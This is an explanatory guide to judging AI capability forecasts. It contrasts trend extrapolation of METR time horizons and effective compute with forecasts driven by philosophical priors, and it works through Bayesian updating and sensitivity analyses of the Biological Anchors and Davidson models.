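# How to Evaluate AI Forecasts: Trend Extrapolation and Philosophical Priors

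## What trend forecasts and prior-driven forecasts are

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will do, or what effects they will have, by some date. Forecasters make these claims in two main ways. Some fit a curve to past measurements of AI progress and extend it to later dates. Others start with a general view of technology, history or intelligence and ask what it implies for AI. The two methods can give very different answers to the same question, such as whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will succeed about half the time at software projects that take a skilled person a year.

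A trend answer might start from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the headline figures from The Information: the best models finish tasks of about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growing from one week to a working year of 50 weeks takes about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at this rate. AI would then reach the year-long project at the end of July 2028, so the answer is yes. But METR (2026) also gives a slower rate for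 the longer period from 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 196 days. At that rate, AI would reach it in late November 2029, and the answer is no. A forecaster who cannot choose between the two rates might say 50%.

Someone else could answer without looking at any of these numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that language models which produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, not software projects, but a forecaster who accepted it and thought that a year-long project requires real planning might put the chance at 1%.

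General views can also lead a forecaster to answer yes. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", a point at which progress becomes too fast for human affairs to go on as before, was inevitable. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Vinge held that one could be surer of the outcome than of the technical steps leading to it. A forecaster who shared this view would say yes to the 2028 question, and would have done so before METR measured anything.

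### The basic terms and Bayes' rule

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim that will turn out true or false by a stated date. A prior is the probability a forecaster gives the claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, so the probability a person holds after reading one METR update is their prior for the next. A philosophical prior comes from general views about intelligence, technology or history rather than from measurements of AI progress.

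Many priors come from a reference class, a set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Electrification is often one of these cases. According to research cited by Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A forecaster who puts AI in the same class will expect slow economic effects.

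A trend is a regular pattern in the measurements of some quantity over time, such as a constant doubling time. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to the measurements and reading future values off it. Besides the time horizon, AI forecasters often extrapolate effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become. If computation grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms need a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters also commonly use a benchmark index, a single score that combines results from many tests, so that the series can continue after models master any one test.

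Evidence for a claim is an observation that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio states how much more probable: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the standard form, in which H is the claim and E the evidence:

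P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E), and what remains is the odds form, which is easier to use:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that at the end of 2027 a new model finishes three-month projects half the time. Both of the forecasters above agree that this result had a probability of 0.8 if year-long projects are coming by the end of 2028 and 0.2 if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The forecaster who began at 50% goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, and should now say 80%. The forecaster who began at 1% goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 4 to 99, and should now say about 3.9%. Both updated correctly by multiplying their odds by 4, even though the first forecast rose by 30 percentage points and the second by only about three.

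The forecaster who starts at 1% would need four independent results of this strength to pass 50%. Three would raise the forecast to 39%, and four to 72%. In practice it would take more than four, because successive models share methods and are often evaluated on the same tests, so their results are not independent. No evidence can change a forecast that starts at exactly 0 or 1, because the odds for or against are then zero, and multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

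### Why every trend forecast contains a prior

The philosophy of induction, the study of inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, gives two reasons to doubt that trend forecasters merely follow the data.

David Hume raised the older problem, the problem of induction, in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. That expectation relies on what Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, since every argument from experience already assumes it. Bayes' rule does not solve the problem, because on the reading Henderson describes, assumptions about uniformity enter the calculation through the prior. But Hume's doubt does not favour sceptics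 about AI, since those who appeal to how slowly factories adopted electricity also assume that the future will resemble the past.

Nelson Goodman's later puzzle bears more directly on curve fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two generalisations conflict about emeralds first examined after the date. Similarly, a curve that doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2026 and is flat from then on fits all of METR's past measurements exactly as well as the plain exponential does.

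Goodman argued that "green" looks just as contrived to someone whose language has "grue" as a basic word, so calling the flat-after-2026 curve contrived is not enough to reject it. He distinguished the two words by their entrenchment, meaning that people have a long history of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Measures of AI differ a good deal in how entrenched they are. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and they tie this growth to hardware economics, which gives a reason for the trend as well as a record. METR introduced the time horizon only in 2025.

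The time horizon raises a milder version of Goodman's puzzle. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for an AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. This means that steady doubling in human time isn't the same as steady progress in difficulty. A forecaster has to assume which of the two will stay steady, because past data don't determine which.

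### How much each part supplies

Prior-driven forecasts usually come with data too. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and, as Fisher and Severini report, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The coal figures were real, but nearly all of the prediction came from his belief that coal was representative of everything else.

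The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological growth will stay exponential. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially and then levels off, but argues that successive technologies add up to unending exponential growth. Modis replies that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of a larger S-curve for an exponential. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from Modis's research, so the two drew opposite conclusions from largely the same numbers. Kurzweil thinks they differ only about how long the levelling off will take, but that is a large difference for anyone trying to forecast a date.

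A sceptic's S-curve depends on a prior as much as an enthusiast's curve does. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put current use in the United States at about 92%. Modis had called the 72% figure notional and said that later data could change the curve, so the gap is weak evidence against Modis as a forecaster, but stronger evidence against treating an S-curve as the neutral choice.

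Forecasters on both sides can also cite METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued, and forecasters who already trusted it will cite the week-long tasks. The article also describes tests that call for judgment. In one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasters who already believed that language models cannot plan will cite that result.

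Nearly all forecasts combine measurements with prior beliefs, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributes than to classify a forecast as "data" or "philosophy". A rough test is to change one and keep the other. In the opening example, replacing a doubling time of 3.6 months with one of 196 days moved the date by sixteen months and changed the answer from yes to no. The measurements therefore affected the answer, given the prior belief that some constant rate would hold. Vinge's answer would have been the same with either figure.

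### The main families of method

Writing for the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues survey forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. They do not present the survey as a systematic review, but it gives a good overview of forecasting methods.

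They describe four main families:

- Expert surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. In a 2023 survey the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2047 to machines that outperform people at every task. The figure a year earlier had been 2060.
- Crowd forecasts and prediction markets pool the estimates of many people. On the forecasting site Metaculus the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a definition less demanding than most.
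- Compute-centric models project when developers will have as much computation as AGI is likely to need. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 took that amount from biology, for instance from the computing power of the brain, and gave a median of around 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later.
- Trend extrapolation continues a measured series, as in the opening example.

An appendix adds methods that explicitly rely on a prior, including one that computes a probability of AGI from the record of unsuccessful attempts to build it so far.

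Forecasters who extrapolate trends rely on priors when they choose which quantity to extrapolate and which curve to fit. In a compute-centric model, the prior is mostly an assumption about how much computation AGI needs, and estimates of the brain's computation alone differ by orders of magnitude.

Surveys and crowd forecasts are harder to interpret because respondents do not state their reasoning. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. Jobs may outlast the ability to automate them, but a gap that large suggests that many of the answers did not come from a worked-out model. Fisher and Severini raise a related worry about Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys instead. They suspect that many respondents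 had absorbed those same arguments. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the creators of the polls, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. The worry is only a reason for caution, because nobody measured what the respondents had read or believed.

### Are the disagreements philosophical?

Fisher and Severini argue that the prominent debates over whether AGI will transform society are fundamentally "subjective, philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change", not disagreements about the technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics make their own long-range predictions using other models, while strong sceptics think such predictions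 are impossible or not worth making.

They say three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and anyone could recognise it; how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology; and whether innovation will outpace, match or fall behind the bottlenecks that slow it. On the third question, they cite economic research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Output can still grow exponentially if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, so this figure weakens the transformationalist position less than it seems to. Whether effort can keep growing that fast is a separate question.

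Part of Fisher and Severini's thesis has good support. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, as one would expect if their priors differ. But Sarma and colleagues treat many of the disputes as empirical and name observations that would bear on them, such as whether models trained with far more computation can handle tasks unlike any they were trained on. Fisher and Severini say that the answers to their three questions are not open to scientific proof. They may be right, but a forecaster does not need proof, because evidence with a likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough to change any prior that is not already 0 or 1.

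Their thesis also fits some forecasts much better than others. It is strongest for claims about society over many decades, where there are few comparable cases and no direct measurements of what is being forecast. Most of it does not apply to the question about year-long software projects by the end of 2028. Whether the machine "really" understands the code does not matter there as long as the project gets finished, and the exponential has to last about two more years, not a century. The forecast still depends on whether METR's measurements keep their pattern for that long and whether success on METR's tasks carries over to a real project.

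## Finding the assumption that decides the answer

In the example of year-long software projects, changing only the doubling time was enough to turn a yes into a no. Sensitivity analysis runs the same kind of test on every input of a forecast:

1. Write the forecast as a calculation, with every input and every step from the inputs to the answer.
2. Mark each input as measured, estimated or assumed. Someone has observed a measured input directly. An estimated input comes from data on something similar, and an assumed one comes from judgement.
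3. Give each input a plausible range. Estimates need wider ranges than measurements, and assumptions need the widest.
4. Move one input at a time across its range, keep the others at their central values, and note how far the answer moves.

The deciding assumption is the input that changes the answer most, and it deserves most of the scrutiny. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is a good forecast to practise on because Cotra stated the inputs openly and later data are available for several of them.

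### The Biological Anchors model

Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could first afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

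Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not measure how much computation one needs. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary from a research group that tracks AI trends, lists six, with the weight Cotra gave to each:

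| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a system with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
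| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. METR's time horizon is a different quantity.

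Three more inputs determined how fast developers could close the gap. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, with growth slowing later and spending capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and algorithms to become twice as efficient every two to three years. Of all these inputs, only GPT-3's computation was close to a measurement. The rates for prices and algorithms were estimates from past trends, and the spending ceiling and the amount of computation needed were assumptions.

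The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her overall view at the time was close to these results, with a median around 2050.

### What the growth rate does to the date

Spending, prices and algorithms together determine how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a constant factor each year, then

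years to close the gap = orders of magnitude in the gap ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put the gap at twelve orders of magnitude, which would take GPT-3's 10²³ to 10³⁵. He reported that Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who published a successor model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. It actually grew about 10.7 times a year.

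- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years, or about 2032.

The 3.6 is probably a slip, because Alexander gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical computation alone. He drew on a report card by John Crox, whose *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) puts the original growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year. Cotra's inputs give a similar rate. Spending that doubles in two years grows 1.41 times a year, prices that halve in 2.5 years contribute a factor of 1.32, and algorithms contribute a factor of 1.26 to 1.41. Multiplied together, these give growth of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050, Cotra's median.

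Step 4 of the procedure starts from the original figure of 2.5, which combines a factor of about 1.9 from physical computation with a factor of about 1.3 from algorithms. Alexander's corrected values are 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms.

| What changes | Yearly growth | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Closes around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 12 | 2050 |
| Algorithms only | 5.7 | 12 | 2036 |
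| Physical computation only | 4.7 | 12 | 2038 |
| Both growth rates | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Computation needed, cut 10,000-fold | 2.5 | 8 | 2040 |

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, and they do move the date most. The table suggests that physical computation mattered almost as much, but its figures for computation are harsher on Cotra than on Davidson, because she allowed for a rapid rise in spending before 2025.

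This arithmetic sets no limit on spending or on how far prices can fall, and it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. It also assumes that developers who can afford enough computation will know how to turn it into transformative AI. Constant growth also eventually meets physical limits. If the largest training run grew by a factor of 3.6 a year for 11.7 years, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ physical FLOP, while Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹.

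### Where the estimate for algorithms came from

Cotra wrote that of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers. They took six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, so the computation required halved roughly every 16 months.

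Cotra then lowered this rate for two sensible reasons. Many researchers can work directly on image classification, which is a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody can directly optimise the cost of training a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

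They would have been right to. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

A sensitivity analysis in 2020 would only partly have caught this. The evidence Cotra cited included halving times from 13 to 36 months. With physical computation growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, the fastest of these gives about 2042 and the slowest about 2052. That ten-year difference would have shown that the estimate of algorithmic progress deserved more work. But a threefold yearly gain means halving in under eight months, which is faster than anything in that range. On the same basis it gives about 2036, so even the fastest cited rate would have produced a date six years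 too late. When an estimate depends on six data points from a different task, its plausible range has to be much wider than the spread of published results.

The corrected value is also uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points for its threefold estimate, combined different evaluations, and could not fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

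Cotra's report runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, and data or careful argument supported most of its inputs. Even so, about 14 years of the answer depended on one adjusted guess.

### Why the anchors mattered less

Critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors. The evolution anchor looked especially odd, since it assumes the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he did not trust the anchors.

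In the formula, an error in the anchors moves the date less than an error in the growth rate, because a growth error compounds every year. If the true requirement is twice Cotra's figure, the date is nine months later at her growth rate. If yearly growth is a factor of 5 instead of 2.5, the date is 13 years earlier.

The way Cotra combined the anchors also kept the median stable. If we add the weights from the smallest anchor to the largest, the medium-horizon anchor raises the total from 30% to 60%, so the midpoint falls within that anchor. Removing the lifetime and evolution anchors leaves it there. Alexander makes the same point when he says the extremes cancel out.

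*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. It argues that averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy answers, but if the process that produced the nematode figure is unsound, cancelling that figure against another extreme gives no reason to trust the remaining anchors. In its view, estimating the computation needed was the hard part, and Cotra got it badly wrong.

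The objection has some force. The anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which at Cotra's growth rate is the difference between 2033 and 2065. The computation needed is therefore the deciding assumption of the 2020 model, as step 4 defines it. Cotra treated it as one, spreading her weights across the whole range and naming horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. She did not do the same for the growth rates, which looked safer. It is still unknown whether the middle of the range was right, and Alexander himself admits that it may have been luck.

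### What two critics noticed

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model mostly repackaged one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law. Alexander thinks this objection fails because AI now seems likely to arrive soon enough that the trend won't have to hold for very long. But nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". The general point was that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely.

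Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also found that the structure of Cotra's model made its results overconfident, because it used single values instead of probability distributions for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve.

A simplified example that treats each anchor as a single number shows how much this can matter. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, it rises by 5.2 orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2033, enough only for the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it rises by 13.4 orders, enough for four anchors with a combined weight of 60%. A forecaster who thought the fast rate unlikely, and gave it one chance in five, would still put the probability by 2033 at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%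 = 16%, about three times the answer from the slow rate alone.

### The same model with other people's inputs

A 2022 forecasting tournament provided a test of the model's sensitivity. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's growth inputs with forecasts from about 30 superforecasters, people selected for their strong forecasting records. The model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090.

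The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though their question was narrower and covered only image classification. The spending assumption made the biggest difference. They expected the cost of the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with about every 2.5 years in Cotra's model, and to reach $35 million by the end of 2024. A training run had already cost more than that by 2023.

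Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed, because the tournament had no question about it, and warned that the model is very sensitive to that input. If the requirement is low enough, even the slow growth predicted by the superforecasters is compatible with very early dates.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model produced about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%, under a definition that required world output to grow more than 15% in a year. The definition may explain part of the difference, but Hadshar also thinks the superforecasters would have rejected some of the model's assumptions. Varying the inputs cannot show whether the calculation itself is right.

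### Davidson's model with corrected inputs

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was still based on effective compute, but added an account of how AI gradually takes over work. His best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them. As AI improves, it attracts investment and speeds up research, and both raise the growth rate. The original version of the model predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040.

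Crox changed two inputs to the model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Raising the growth of effective compute from a factor of 2.5 a year to about 12 moved the date only to late 2034. Lowering the computation needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, with growth unchanged, moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the 2030 date is Crox's average across several scenarios, some with slower growth. Alexander attributes the earlier date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but the lower computation requirement had a larger effect on its own.

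Crox derived the lower requirement by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using Davidson's curve to calculate how much additional effective compute would take them to 100%. He said the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered values from 1% to 10%. The growth correction has much better support than the lower requirement, so the evidence for 2034 is stronger than the evidence for 2030.

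Faster growth also changes which input matters most, and the corrected model now depends mainly on how long that growth lasts. Crox put the systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude below the requirement. At 12 times a year, closing that gap takes about five years, or a little over seven if the requirement is raised to 10³⁵, as in his most conservative scenario. But if growth dropped at once to 2.25 times a year, the pace that scenario eventually reaches, closing the original gap would take 15 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth can continue until 2030, and lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

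## Checking what the trend measures and whether the claim follows

Effective compute, the quantity that the Biological Anchors model is based on, is an input to AI, so a forecaster who extends it has to assume what AI systems will be able to do with a given amount of computation. The time horizon avoids that assumption because it measures what AI systems do. But most claims that people base on it require two further inferences, one from METR's tasks to software work in general and another from software work to a conclusion such as "AI can replace programmers". A forecast can fail at either inference even if the trend continues exactly as predicted.

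### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. Drew Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure in detail:

1. METR assembles a set of software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
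3. Each AI attempts the same tasks several times from the same instructions, and METR records every success and failure. How long the AI takes does not matter.
4. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, which is a falling S-shape here, to the probability of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

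The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α. The slope β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

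An AI with α = 5 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(5/0.6), or about 322 minutes. These values are illustrative, chosen to match the 320 minutes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The same AI's 80% horizon is 65 minutes, and its 99% horizon is under two minutes, though few forecasters would trust the curve that far from its middle. The 80% figure also depends heavily on the slope, β. If β were 0.4 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would drop to 29 minutes.

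An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours can do some five-hour tasks dependably and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, each by one AI on one task, and found that 83% were unanimous, meaning the AI either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs had been independent, METR's curve would have predicted about 60%. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

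Release dates are not used to fit these curves. The exponential trend appears only when METR plots the resulting horizons against those dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the trend.

### How precise the estimates are

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. For 29% of the tasks in the whole suite, the length is a value supplied by an expert rather than the average of timed successes.

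The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a smaller part to new evaluation software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

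Errors in the human task times affect METR's time horizons much more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in those times, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some engineers fail is harder than it looks from the successful times alone. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

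A factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at METR's latest rate. A bias that grows with task length would matter more because it would make the growth rate itself wrong. ErnestScribbler suggests that this would happen if METR assigned its harder tasks to stronger engineers, since those tasks would then look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

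A trend also becomes hard to measure when models approach the ceiling of the test. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the model had come close to exhausting it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate, so one such result cannot show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

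The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes affects the scale itself. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve and tested it on held-out tasks, where it did better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their scores. For some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs the two methods nearly agree, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

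Nguyen and Fithian also point out that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. If three-month and year-long projects turn out to be about equally hard for an AI, its horizon could jump from three months to a year very quickly. If difficulty climbs steeply in between, the same increase could take much longer than two doubling times.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

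In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which raised the longest time horizon the suite could measure. This allowed METR to estimate a one-week horizon for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The one-week figure is good evidence that the models' horizons are well over a day, but much weaker evidence that they are 40 hours rather than 20 or 80.

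METR also added open-ended tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluations that models designed were still of no use to METR, but they had improved. A year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend. As METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review, such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

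We have reason to expect slower progress on them, because developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer at once. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of where this works badly, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across benchmarks. Progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in a set-up that developers had not focused on in training, but there was too little data to rule it out.

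The kinds of tasks that can be scored automatically are easier for METR to measure and for developers to train AI on. METR's original suite therefore probably over-represents the work on which AI improves fastest, even if no developer trained on METR's own tasks.

Human time predicts an AI's success well on METR's software tasks, but it may not be a useful scale outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it did not predict success well: METR's own attempt to apply the method to video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases, β in the formula is close to zero. With β = 0.1, an AI with a 50% horizon of one working week would have an 80% horizon of about ten seconds. Both figures would be correct, but an employer could learn little from them.

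AI performance also varies widely within software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own research work, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A forecast about "software" that averages these results would be inaccurate for both kinds of task.

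### From task length to replacing programmers

Even if METR's numbers are exactly right, a forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace programmers still needs a bridge assumption, a claim that links the measured quantity to the event being forecast. Here, the assumption is that AI can do the job once it can complete tasks of a certain length. The table starts from a one-week horizon on 20 November 2026 and shows what three candidate lengths imply.

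| Length that would be enough | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (4 weeks) | 2.0 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| One year (50 weeks) | 5.6 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| Ten years (500 weeks) | 9.0 | July 2029 | September 2031 |

Moving from a month to ten years delays the date by 25 months at the fast rate and 45 months at the slow one. We cannot determine which row is right by measuring the trend.

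A reasonable argument for a short task length is that most large programs consist of pieces that take one person days or weeks, so a few experienced people could plan the pieces and hand them to AI. On this view, a month would be plenty for replacing most programmers, though perhaps not the planners. The argument for a longer task length is that the pieces interact. A poor decision in the first month of a project may do no visible harm until the second year, and someone who has only ever worked for a month at a time has never had to deal with the consequences.

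A third possibility is that no time horizon would be long enough. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relied on time horizons in its forecasts but has doubted that any finite value would do. The doubt is reasonable given how METR builds its tasks. METR puts what the engineer needs to know in the instructions and grades the result with a program or against a set standard. Even a ten-year task built this way would not require an engineer to find out what a customer wants, remember why a colleague rejected an idea, or notice that the specification is wrong, all of which working programmers have to do.

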